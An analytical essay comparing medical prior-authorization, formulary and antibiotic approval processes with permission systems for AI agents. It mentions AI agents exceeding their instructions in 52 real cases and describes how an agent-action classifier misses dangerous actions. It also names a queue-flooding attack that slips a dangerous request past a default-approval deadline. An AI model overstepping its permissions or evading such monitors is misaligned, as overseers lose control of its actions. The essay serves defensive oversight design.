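People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure well below 81%. But people who are too ill or too busy to appeal may have strong cases as well. Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. According to HHS OIG, an insurer may refuse a request because it can't get the doctor's records before the deadline, then approve it when the records arrive with the appeal.

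Independent reviewers, by contrast, uphold most of the refusals they review. *Trends in Formulary Coverage of Nonprotected Class Drugs Granted FDA Accelerated Approval* (Jazowski and Dusetzina, 2025) reports that the Part D contractor decided 44,812 appeals in 2024 and that 94.3% of the decisions were unfavorable. Insurers had already reversed the refusals that were easiest to reverse before these appeals reached the contractor. Many of the remaining requests also fail because of a legal coverage rule, which does not settle whether the drug would help the patient. Of 396 unfavorable decisions about ten drugs, 48% were mainly because the use was off-label, meaning that the FDA had not approved it.

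Appeals also don't measure wrongful approvals, because nobody appeals an approval. Some requests never become refusals that a patient can appeal. When CMS audited insurers holding 135 Part D contracts in 2017, one of the most common problems was that staff had recorded coverage requests as complaints or customer service inquiries. A company could make a similar mistake with an AI agent if its support staff answered escalations informally and logged only the ones they formally rejected.

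A better method is to have an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of both approvals and refusals. Medicare does part of this. According to CMS's *2024 audit and enforcement report*, auditors review samples of drug claims that insurers rejected at the pharmacy. Until 2019, CMS also checked a sample of rejections each year from insurers it wasn't auditing. In 2017 it reviewed at most 30 cases for each of 412 contracts and found at least one improper rejection under 72 of them.

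### Approval prompts and model reviewers

When a coding agent attempts an action outside its allowlist, the usual exception route is a prompt for the user's approval. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of these prompts. They compare them to browser security warnings, which users click through more than 90% of the time without reading.

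Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Auto mode replaces most of these clicks with decisions by another model, called a classifier. A fixed allowlist still lets through tools that only read or search, and the agent can edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which decides whether to block each one. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A Medicare reviewer, by contrast, relies heavily on the requester's argument.

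The classifier works in two passes, and the first is quick and cautious. In tests on real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second pass reconsiders only what the first one blocked, which cut that figure to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. These are the error rates Anthropic has published for the complete system:

| Test | Error | Rate |
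|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Dangerous action allowed | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | Dangerous action allowed | 11% |

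The 17% rate is the most realistic measure of wrongful approvals because it comes from agents working on their assigned tasks. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the wrongful approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user.

Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer alternative, much as a pharmacist suggests another drug. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to prompting the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

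Auto mode became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode is close to intent anchoring, which Wang and colleagues found in none of the 21 systems they surveyed in April.

### Two readings of a 93% approval rate

If a user approves 930 of 1,000 prompts, the 93% approval rate doesn't show how well the user judged them. The user may have judged every prompt correctly, approving 930 harmless actions and rejecting 70 dangerous ones. In that case the allowlist is too narrow, because it sends hundreds of routine actions for review. Or the user may have stopped reading and approved almost everything, including most of the dangerous actions.

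An insurer's refusal rate depends partly on how many services require its approval. In 2024, according to KFF, Elevance's Medicare Advantage plans received 3.0 requests per member and refused 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth's received 1.0 and refused 12.8%. Both companies refused about 13 requests for every 100 members, but Elevance's members and their doctors had to make many more requests that were approved. A high approval rate can therefore result from requiring approval too often, though the pattern isn't universal (Centene had many requests and a high refusal rate), and the companies' members may differ.

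There is good evidence that Claude Code asked for permission too often. The classifier's first pass, which blocks uncertain cases, still allowed more than 90% of harmless actions. Anthropic also reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The evidence that users had stopped reading permission prompts comes from planted requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught only 6 that it missed, so a tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943.

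The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue. But they missed five out of six even at the start, so showing people fewer prompts in a session might not be enough to make them read carefully. They may have brought the habit of not reading carefully from their ordinary work. They also had less to lose than a programmer with a real project, so the 13.6% catch rate may understate how well users protect their own code. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the comparison favoring the classifier.

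Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people will read something that seems worth reading. However, they may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, while there is little to dislike about a routine command.

Both readings are probably right. The first helps cause the second, because people who see hundreds of harmless prompts learn that reading them wastes time.

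An operator that wants to explain its own approval rate could collect similar data. The most useful test is to plant dangerous requests, disabled so they can't do harm, in ordinary work at different times of day and count how many the reviewer catches. Planting harmless requests that look unusual would also measure wrongful refusals. The operator could also check whether refusals are concentrated where the risk is. Maccabi's committee approved 84% of requests, but it refused 59% of the expensive ones and 3% of the others, so its members were evidently paying attention to cost. If a manager refuses $60 refunds as often as $6,000 ones, the refusals are probably close to random. Response times are weaker evidence, though a reviewer who responds to a long command within half a second can't have assessed it.

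### Turning repeated approvals into list entries

If reviewers keep approving the same kind of request, it may belong on the allowlist. American insurers do something similar with "gold cards", which exempt doctors from review if their requests nearly always succeed. Medicare adopted a rule in December 2025 that allows an exemption for suppliers of certain medical equipment if at least 90% of their requests succeed. Claude Code would have met that threshold with users who approved 97% of its prompts, but they probably approved many without reading them, and an approval is evidence that a request was safe only if somebody checked the request.

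Gold cards exempt the requester, but a hospital can also change a drug's entry on its list. When Martino and colleagues reviewed their list, they proposed letting cancer doctors use palonosetron, an anti-nausea drug, on the wards, because current cost and usage no longer justified restricting it to outpatients. Changing the entry is usually the better model for agents, because an agent that handles refunds well may still be dangerous with the tool for deleting accounts.

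The number of checked approvals needed before an agent can act without review depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the shop's managers carefully examine 300 requests for refunds between $50 and $100, each with a photo of the damage, and find nothing wrong. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. Here that limit is 1%. Even at that rate, wrong refunds would cost the shop at most $1 per request on average, probably less than the manager's time, so it would make sense to let the agent pay these refunds itself. But 300 flawless approvals wouldn't justify letting it delete customer accounts without review, because one wrong deletion in a hundred would be far too many.

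The new entry should also be no broader than the approvals behind it, so here it should cover refunds of up to $100 with a photo, not the refund tool in general. Almost half of Claude Code users, however, have written standing rules that permit practically any command. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

Frequent requests are a good guide to where a list needs attention, but they don't reliably show what to add. Nazar and colleagues cite a study of three Dutch teaching hospitals in which doctors went outside the list more for newly marketed drugs and in drug classes where the list was very restrictive, which are sensible places to look for gaps. But doctors also tended to go outside the list for drugs that patients were already taking when they arrived, and a patient's attachment to a drug doesn't make it better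 than the listed one.

Once routine cases move onto the list, the approval rate for the rest should fall, because a larger share of them will be doubtful. KFF notes the same effect with gold cards, which can make an insurer look stricter by removing requests it would have approved anyway. If a shop expanded its agent's allowlist, the share of escalations that managers approve could fall from 95% to 70% because they see fewer routine requests, even if the agent is as reliable as before.

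## Delay and queues in the exception route

Moving routine requests onto the list also shortens the wait for the remaining ones, often by a much larger percentage than the drop in requests. This is because waits grow slowly while a reviewer has spare time, then very steeply as the reviewer nears full capacity.

### Why waits grow so sharply

Suppose a reviewer can handle 24 requests an hour, or one every two and a half minutes, and only 20 arrive. Some requests may still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If nothing arrives for ten minutes, the reviewer can't save that time for the eight requests that arrive in the next ten. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps there are in which to clear a backlog.

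In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to decision is

mean time = 1/(m − r)

where *r* requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle *m* per hour. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions an hour, and 1% of these are outside the allowlist. The reviewer receives 20 requests an hour, and each takes 1/(24 − 20) of an hour, or 15 minutes. The table shows what happens when that share changes.

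| Actions outside the list | Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 42% | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 20 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 1.1% | 22 | 92% | 30 minutes |
| 1.15% | 23 | 96% | 1 hour |
| 1.2% | 24 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 20 requests an hour to 23 quadruples the time from request to decision. Running 15% more agents would cause the same increase, even if the company left the list unchanged. At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer could keep up only by never being idle, so any time lost to a gap in arrivals adds to a backlog that never reliably clears.

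The exact times depend on the formula's assumptions that there is one reviewer, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary widely, and nobody gives up waiting. If every review took exactly two and a half minutes, the mean time at 23 requests an hour would be about 31 minutes instead of 60, which is still more than three times the mean at 20 requests an hour, also with fixed review times. Waits are longer when requests arrive in bursts, as when a courier breaks a whole shipment of kettles and dozens of customers request refunds at once.

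The formula also assumes that the queue has run long enough for average delays to level off, which takes days at 23 requests an hour. A reviewer who starts each morning with no requests waiting would see shorter delays than those in the table.

Waiting can also create work. *The Impact of Delays on Service Times in the Intensive Care Unit* points out that most queueing models of healthcare ignore this, even though a patient who waits a long time may get sicker and need a longer stay. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's request might also have to deal with a customer who has complained twice since the request arrived. Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, but then dangerous requests get through.

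A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the hour to about three minutes. Each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time, which a manager might see as waste. Green writes in *Queueing Theory and Modeling* that hospitals use queueing models less than banks, airlines and police departments, which routinely use them to allocate staff and other resources. In *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 58% of the American children's hospitals surveyed reported too little money to staff their antibiotic programs.

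### Nine days for a heart drug

The best evidence that a slow exception route harms patients comes from Ontario. After a heart attack, doctors often open the blocked artery and insert a stent, a small tube that holds it open. Clots can form in a new stent, so patients take clopidogrel (Plavix) along with aspirin. Ontario's public drug program used to require prior authorization for clopidogrel. In September 2003, the program dropped that requirement for certain uses, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

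Jackevicius, Tu and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular outcomes after a change in prescription policy for clopidogrel*, studied all Ontario patients aged 65 or over who received a stent after a heart attack between April 2000 and March 2005. Tanaka (2008), in *Faster Medication = Fewer Heart Attacks, According to a New Study*, an article from Jackevicius's university, reports 3,438 patients before the policy change and 2,733 after it. The first row of the table comes from NEJM's summary and the last from Tanaka.

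| Outcome | Prior authorization | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filled a clopidogrel prescription immediately after discharge | 11% | 64% |
| Filled one within 30 days | 35% | 88% |
| Median time to the first prescription | 9 days | 0 days |
| Died, had another heart attack or needed another heart procedure within a year | 15% | 11% |
| Readmitted for a heart attack within a year | 5% | 3% |

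If the policy change caused the whole difference in the fourth row, it prevented a death, heart attack or further procedure in about 110 of the 2,733 later patients. The rate of major bleeding, the main danger of clopidogrel, did not change, so prior authorization doesn't seem to have been protecting these patients from the drug's side effects.

The study compared two periods, with no other province as a control. Jackevicius and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but heart care may have improved over those five years for other reasons. That could explain some of the fall from 15% to 11%, but it could hardly explain the jump in prescriptions from 35% to 88%.

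It is also unclear how much of the harm came from delay. Only 35% of the earlier patients had clopidogrel within 30 days, so the nine-day median can only describe those who eventually filled a prescription. Some patients may never have taken the drug, which may have caused more harm than the nine-day delay.

A more direct study of delay followed 15,629 stent patients, nearly a third of whom did not fill their clopidogrel prescription within three days of leaving the hospital. Among patients with bare metal stents, 22% of those who filled it late died or returned with a heart attack within two years, compared with 8% of the rest. For drug-releasing stents, the figures were 18% and 8%. People who are slow to fill one prescription may also be sicker or neglect their other treatment, so the delay probably caused only part of this difference. But the extra risk was greatest in the first 30 days,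 as one would expect if clots in new stents were responsible.

After 2003, Ontario still set conditions for using clopidogrel, but doctors no longer had to wait for someone to confirm that a patient met them. The shop's rule allowing refunds of up to $100 with a photo would work the same way.

### The first dose of an antibiotic

In a serious infection, a delay of hours may matter. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010), in *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing of Antimicrobial Administration*, studied 3,251 urgent orders for antibiotics and similar drugs at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., doctors needed approval from an infection specialist or a pharmacist for the restricted drugs, but at night the hospital allowed the first dose without approval.

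| Urgent orders | Given over 1 hour after the order: day | Night | Given over 2 hours after the order: day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted drugs | 46.1% | 38.8% | 24.0% | 16.4% |
| Unrestricted drugs | 36.4% | 36.6% | 15.1% | 14.3% |

Patients received restricted drugs sooner at night, but the times for unrestricted drugs barely changed, so the hospital was not simply faster at night. The approval process therefore seems to have delayed about 7 in 100 urgent daytime orders past one hour. More than a third of orders took over an hour even without approval, so approval was not the main cause of late doses. Winters and colleagues excluded 86 orders outside a four-hour window as probable errors or changes of plan, so they may have missed the longest delays.

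In *Effect of Meropenem Restriction on Time Between Order and Administration*, Le, Kang and colleagues (2020) compared a medical intensive care unit in Virginia before and after it restricted the antibiotic meropenem. They concluded that patients got the drug sooner after the restriction, and suspect that nurses gave restricted drugs higher priority. However, the before-and-after figure in their abstract covers only the time from approval to dose, not the wait for approval. Cochrane rates the evidence that restrictions delay treatment as low-certainty.

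Neither hospital study measured whether late doses harmed patients. *Prehospital Administration of Antibiotics for Patients with Suspected Severe Infection*, a recent review, notes that previous studies did not consistently find fewer deaths with earlier antibiotics in sepsis patients who were not in shock. An hour's wait for approval may therefore matter little for many patients, but it is a bad risk for those in shock.

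### Children with bowel disease

Insurers' reviews can take weeks. In *National perspectives of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers*, Constant, Adler and colleagues (2025) asked an email list of specialists in children's digestive diseases for examples of patients whose treatment an insurer had delayed or refused. The final sample had 113 children with inflammatory bowel disease.

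Insurers eventually approved 77% of the requests. For approved requests, the median delay was 18 days, and staff spent a median of three hours on calls and paperwork. The doctors judged that 60% of the children had suffered harm, which could mean surgery, a transfusion or a worse quality of life, and 21% had been hospitalized.

These percentages don't measure how often such delays harm children because, as Constant and colleagues acknowledge, doctors with bad experiences were more likely to reply and to remember the details. Suppose 1,000 children faced a delay and it harmed 100 of them. If doctors reported 65 of the harmed children and 44 of the 900 others, 60% of the reported cases would involve harm, even though the true rate was 10%.

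Comparisons within the sample are slightly more informative. The median delay was 28 days for children whose doctors reported harm and 10 days for the others. Doctors also reported harm for 58% of the children whose requests eventually succeeded, not much below the 65% for those whose requests failed. So a correct decision may help little if it comes late. But doctors who believed a delay had hurt a child may also have remembered it as longer.

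Surveys of doctors' opinions give more alarming figures. Constant and colleagues cite one in which 83% of gastroenterologists reported an adverse outcome from a delayed authorization, and another in which over a third of physicians believed that prior authorization had led to serious adverse effects in their patients. These opinions are weak evidence of how often harm occurs. In a 2018 survey, doctors who treat adults averaged 31 authorizations a week, or about 1,500 a year. Even if only one in 1,000 ended badly, most of these doctors would soon have a case to report.

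### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can increase its capacity to review requests by hiring reviewers or making each request quicker to handle. Mount Auburn Hospital in Massachusetts added a specialist pharmacist to its approval process and simplified its requests. *Improving Adherence to an Antibiotic Pre-Authorization Protocol* (Sutton, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of orders following the approval procedure rose from 23.8% to 86.2%. The first figure comes from only 18 orders, and the counts given (5 of 18) make 28%. The paper doesn't report how long doctors waited. The cost of adding capacity is mainly salaries, including those of reviewers who are sometimes idle.

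An insurer can pay for an emergency first supply of a drug before deciding whether to cover it. In 2002 Alberta Blue Cross, a Canadian insurer, covered one month of clopidogrel in this way, then rejected further claims unless the patient had special authorization. Jackevicius suggested a similar temporary supply after the Ontario study. With this approach, the insurer pays for some drugs it would have refused. The patient also still needs a decision within the month, because treatment will be interrupted on day 31 if the doctor forgets the form.

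A legal deadline like Medicare's gives the insurer a reason to hire enough reviewers, but doesn't add capacity by itself. If 26 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 24, the backlog will grow by about 16 requests in eight hours, whatever the deadline is. The reviewer then has to hurry, miss the deadline or refuse requests that still lack a document.

Under approval by default, a request succeeds if nobody answers in time. This removes an insurer's incentive to let requests wait, so the rule makes more sense for insurers than for a company reviewing its own agents.

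If requests take effect automatically at a deadline, some will go through without review, and the share rises as the queue gets busier. If 30 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 24, at least a fifth will go through without review. At 48 requests an hour, at least half will. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads could make it flood the queue with harmless requests, then wait for a dangerous one to pass the deadline.

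A hospital can let urgent cases skip the queue or the review. *The impact of antimicrobial stewardship program designed to shorten antibiotics use* describes a hospital where doctors on general wards needed approval before using restricted antibiotics. In intensive care, they could start urgent treatment, with a default limit of three days, and specialists reviewed it afterwards. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee similarly lifts its restriction on meropenem for a patient's first 72 hours in intensive care.

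If urgent cases go to the front of the same queue, everyone else waits longer. For the reviewer who receives 23 requests an hour, a request takes 60 minutes on average, including the wait. If 5 of the 23 are urgent, those take about 6 minutes each and the others about 75. If requesters label 12 as urgent, those take about 7 minutes each and the others nearly two hours. Requesters therefore have a good reason to call a case urgent, and more reason as others do so.

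Doctors seem to stretch categories such as "urgent" and "emergency". Winters and colleagues suspect that some "urgent" orders at Johns Hopkins were for infections that weren't serious. In *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital*, a study from Vietnam, approval forms broke the rules mainly because doctors submitted them late in cases that were not emergencies.

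### Treating first and reviewing within a day

Hospitals often use provisional release at night, when few specialists are available to approve a drug before treatment starts. In the US, 61% of children's programs that use preauthorization let doctors start restricted drugs overnight and require approval only to continue them.

Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,158-bed hospital in St. Louis, adopted provisional release at all hours in September 2019. Doctors could order up to 24 hours of certain restricted drugs without approval. The hospital's antibiotic team received immediate notice of each order and reviewed it within a day. Continuing treatment after a provisional order required a new order, and only infectious disease specialists could order more than 24 hours of treatment.

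In *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 149 orders from the first eight months and found that 88% met the hospital's criteria for appropriate use.

| Type of order | Number | Met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional only | 43 orders | 72% |
| Provisional, then continued by a specialist | 68 orders in 34 patients | 100% |
| Started by a specialist | 38 orders | 97% |

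The 72% figure makes doctors' judgment look worse than it was, because specialists presumably continued the well-founded treatments and let the doubtful ones lapse. Across both groups that began provisionally, about 65 of 77 starts (84%) met the criteria. Many of the orders that did not meet them were also for ampicillin/sulbactam, which the hospital had restricted only because of a shortage. Surgeons used it to prevent infections, which the shortage rules did not allow. Only 46% of the provisional-only orders for ampicillin/sulbactam met the criteria, compared with 83% for acyclovir, an antiviral drug.

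Smith and colleagues found no sign that doctors were avoiding the specialists by placing a new 24-hour order each day. Nobody repeated a provisional-only order, and use of the restricted drugs stayed at about 14 orders a month. In 38 of the 43 provisional-only cases, according to the records, the doctor had intended less than a day of treatment. None of those patients got worse or needed further treatment for the infection.

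The new system moved some of the delay to the second day. In 8 of the 34 patients whose treatment continued, the first dose under the specialist's order came at least 90 minutes late, with a median delay of over four hours. Two of these delays had a documented reason, such as a medical procedure. A late second dose is probably less dangerous than a late first one. *The effect of delays in second-dose antibiotics on patients with severe sepsis* (Kuttab, 2021) found no association between late second doses and deaths.

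Smith and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show that provisional release was as careful as the strict approval it replaced, or that it was faster. The study also covered only eight months at one hospital, which may have been too short for doctors to discover a loophole.

Duke University Hospital had required approval at all hours for meropenem and the antifungal micafungin, then let doctors start them without approval between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Yarrington, Wrenn and colleagues examined 1,728 new orders from before and after the change, over 61 weeks (*Effect of Loosening Overnight Restrictions on Antimicrobial Starts*). They looked for "stealth dosing", in which doctors hold back an order until the evening to avoid asking for approval, and found none.

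The overnight share of orders rose from about 13% to 17%. Total orders also began to trend upward, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once Yarrington and colleagues removed a single unusual week. The poster doesn't show whether the extra overnight orders were unnecessary or were for patients who would previously have waited until morning.

### When an agent's action can't be undone

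Provisional release suits antibiotics because a reviewer who disagrees the next day can still stop most of the treatment. In general, it makes sense to act first and review later when

share of bad requests × harm done before review < share of good requests × cost of waiting

Suppose a shop's AI agent asks to delete customer accounts, and 1% of its requests are mistaken. Each wrong deletion costs the shop $5,000, and each day of delay to a correct one costs $1. If review takes a day, deleting accounts before review would cost an average of $50 per request in wrong deletions and save about $1 in delay. The shop should wait for review, because a later review can't undo a permanent deletion.

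If "delete" hides the account for 30 days before erasing it, a reviewer can restore a wrongly deleted account for perhaps $10. Acting before review then costs 10 cents per request and still saves about $1. Making the action reversible can therefore be a better investment than speeding up the review. A shop could likewise hold outgoing payments for an hour, or have its agent draft emails without sending them.

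Allowing part of an action while the rest awaits approval can also reduce delay, as with the hospital's 24-hour supply. The agent could immediately refund $50 of the $80 for the cracked kettle and ask a manager to approve the other $30. If the manager refuses, the shop has lost no more than its existing limit allowed. Many actions, such as sending a confidential file, can't be divided this way.

Approval by default is unsuitable for permanent actions because it would let a deletion through when the reviewers were too busy to look. A deadline can still help if an unanswered request goes to a second reviewer and the action stays blocked in the meantime. Triage also works because it changes only the order of review, but the shop should base urgency on the type of action or the amount at stake, not on the agent's description.

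Some actions are both permanent and urgent, such as canceling a large transfer that looks fraudulent. Doctors in a similar position often give a bridging treatment, a different drug to use while the patient waits. Nearly half the children in the study by Constant and colleagues received one. An agent could have a similar permitted action, such as freezing the transfer until someone decides whether to cancel it. Bridging can also cause harm, since some children had to take steroids they would otherwise have avoided, and freezing a legitimate transfer could make a customer miss a house purchase. The bridging action therefore needs vetting too, ideally before the first emergency.

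A decision that takes an hour may also be out of date by the time it arrives. A manager might approve the kettle refund at 3 p.m. without knowing that the customer's bank had returned her money at 2:30. If the agent then pays the refund, she gets her money back twice, for a total of $160. When a payment would be hard to recover, the software should check the order again just before paying.

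## Workarounds and gaming

A slow exception process also tempts doctors to avoid it or to slant what they tell the reviewer. Suppose a woman develops a fever two days after an operation. Her chest X-ray is unclear, and at 9:15 p.m. her surgeon wants to give her meropenem. The hospital restricts the drug to a few uses, including hospital-acquired pneumonia, and doctors must call an infection specialist for approval of orders placed between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m.

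In one version of the story, the surgeon calls the specialist and says that the patient has a fever and an unclear X-ray. He admits this may not be pneumonia, but he is worried because she had a resistant infection last year. This is honest advocacy, however hard he argues, because the specialist has the same information he does and can still refuse.

In another version, he games the hospital's criterion by saying that she has pneumonia. The request now meets the criterion on paper, but he doesn't know whether the criterion is actually met.

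A surgeon can also avoid requesting approval by waiting 45 minutes and ordering the drug at 10 p.m., when nobody has to approve it. This is a workaround, even though it breaks no written rule and everything on the order is true. It delays a drug the surgeon thinks the patient needs, and no specialist reviews the choice until morning.

Advocacy can be hard to distinguish from gaming. If the surgeon mentions the fever but leaves out a reassuring blood test because the specialist would then refuse the request, he misleads the specialist without saying anything false. A surgeon who misremembers the blood test isn't gaming, though the decision may be just as wrong.

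### An outbreak on paper

In May 1998 the rate of infections caught in the University of Virginia Hospital jumped by 30%. *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections* (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003) describes the search for an outbreak, which found none. The increase affected all four major body sites. It began in the same month and on the same adult wards as the hospital's program to control antibiotics, months before antibiotic use changed much. According to Hospital Infection Control's *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (2000), no single germ was responsible, and reported infections with no identified germ roughly doubled.

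The program required doctors to document an infection as the reason for an antibiotic. Before it began, a doctor could treat a patient with a fever and a doubtful X-ray without writing "pneumonia". Afterwards the doctor had to write it, and the nurses who tracked infections counted it. Calfee and colleagues conclude that doctors had lowered their threshold for recording an infection to justify the prescribing they were already doing.

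The new paperwork explains only part of the 30% increase. The hospital was also admitting fewer patients and keeping them for less time, which raises the infection rate per day of care even if the number of infections stays the same. Calfee told Hospital Infection Control that this accounted for about half of the increase. Recorded infections rose from 146 to 171 a month, so the paperwork probably added about 25 a month.

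The evidence is circumstantial, but a real outbreak would be unlikely to affect every part of the body and mostly miss the wards outside the program. Not all of the 25 were gaming, however. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, and writes it down because there is now a form to fill in, is being honest. Gaming would mean recording more certainty than the doctor had, and the records don't show how certain the doctor was.

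### Waiting until ten o'clock

Some doctors seem to wait for the approval desk to close. In *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007) studied a hospital with the same approval hours as the example. After 10 p.m., doctors there could start restricted drugs without approval, but according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, they needed approval the next day to continue them.

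Between 10 and 11 p.m., 57.0% of orders for antimicrobials (antibiotics and similar drugs) were for restricted ones, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. For every 43 unrestricted orders in that hour, there were 57 restricted ones, whereas the usual mix would have produced about 43. Doctors may therefore have held back up to a quarter of that hour's restricted orders.

LaRosa and colleagues also checked how often patients stayed on a restricted drug the next day.

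| Patients who continued the drug | Ordered 9–10 p.m. | Ordered 10–11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 98.1% | 60.0% |
| Other | 84.2% | 70.8% |

They take this as a sign that the later orders were more often unnecessary or against guidelines, which is probably right. But the gap would exist even if no doctor had waited, because a specialist had already approved the 9 p.m. orders, and requests that the specialist turned down never became orders. The table is therefore better evidence that approval screens out doubtful treatment than that doctors avoid asking for approval. The 57% figure has a milder form of the same problem, since some of the extra orders may come from doctors who did not wait but would have been refused earlier in the evening.

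Waiting helps a doctor only if the rule is looser at some hours than at others. Smith and colleagues, who saw no gaming, studied a hospital that allowed provisional release around the clock. A hospital can also make waiting less attractive by limiting what doctors can order without approval during the looser hours. *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital* (Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi, 2026) describes a policy at Texas Children's Hospital that permits a single dose of meropenem without approval between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The hospital adopted it because overnight calls were wearing out the specialists. A doctor who waits until 10 p.m. gets one dose and still has to consult a specialist in the morning.

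### Wrong information without dishonesty

A reviewer can also act on false information given by mistake. Linkin, Paris and colleagues (2006), in *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, compared what doctors said in approval calls with the patients' medical records. In 39% of the calls, the doctor got at least one clinically important type of information wrong, such as which antimicrobials the patient was already taking. The odds of an error were about twice as high in calls from surgical services, and about twice as high when a doctor training in infectious diseases took the call as when a pharmacist did.

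The study didn't measure intent. Some callers may have been gaming the system, but a tired junior doctor passing on a colleague's request can also get facts wrong by mistake.

The errors seem to matter whether or not they are deliberate. For *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007), an expert panel read case summaries drawn from the records for 200 calls and agreed in 163 cases on whether the reviewer's advice was appropriate. Inaccurate information roughly doubled the odds of inappropriate advice, after adjustment for other differences between the cases. For errors about microbiology, such as which bacteria the laboratory had found, the odds were 7.5 times as high. The panel's most common objection was that the patient did not need antimicrobials, so many of these errors probably led to wrongful approvals.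 A reviewer who read the laboratory result directly would avoid the most damaging errors, including any deliberate ones.

Missing paperwork can also look like evasion. In *Stealth Stewardship* (Kim, Greenfield and colleagues, 2023), staff at Virginia Commonwealth University's health system couldn't find approvals for 43 of 179 orders for restricted drugs (24%). They called this "stealth use", a term that implies more evasion than the details show.

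| Orders without a documented approval | Number |
|---|---|
| Infection specialists were already seeing the patient | 20 |
| The approval had run out | 16 |
| Preventive antifungal approved during an earlier admission | 5 |
| Drug the patient already took at home | 2 |

Kim and colleagues blame staff turnover, frequent handovers and a lack of continuing education about the rules. Their audit left out the overnight hours, when the hospital lifts its restrictions, so it could not have detected anyone waiting for those hours to begin. A company using AI agents could easily avoid the problem of the 16 expired approvals, because software can make permissions expire automatically.

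### What doctors admit to

Evidence of deliberate gaming comes mainly from doctors' own reports. For *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (2000), Wynia and colleagues mailed a survey to a random sample of 1,124 American physicians in 1998, and 720 replied. Of these, 39% said that in the past year they had at least "sometimes" used one of three tactics to get a patient's care covered. According to FPM's *Monitor* (2000), 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was, 24% had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10% had recorded symptoms the patient didn't have.

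Exaggeration was nearly three times as common as invention. Doctors exaggerated mostly to keep patients from being sent home early, so the 39% doesn't measure false requests for drugs. Doctors may have underreported something that could get them prosecuted. The survey is also old. Rachel Werner, a doctor who later studied the same behavior, said in Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment* that the behavior had become much less common as insurers relaxed their limits, though she expected the limits to return.

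According to Relias Media, 28.5% of the doctors in the 1998 survey agreed that good care now required gaming the system, but only 15.3% agreed that gaming it for patients' benefit was generally ethical. At least one doctor in eight therefore thought gaming was necessary but did not agree that it was generally ethical.

Doctors were more likely to use the tactics if they felt pressed for time or if patients had asked them to deceive an insurer. Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that a doctor with eight minutes left in a visit may not want to spend 30 minutes discussing why one drug is better than another. *Support for physician deception of insurance companies* (2003) put hypothetical cases to 700 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia, and 26% thought the doctor should misrepresent the patient's condition.

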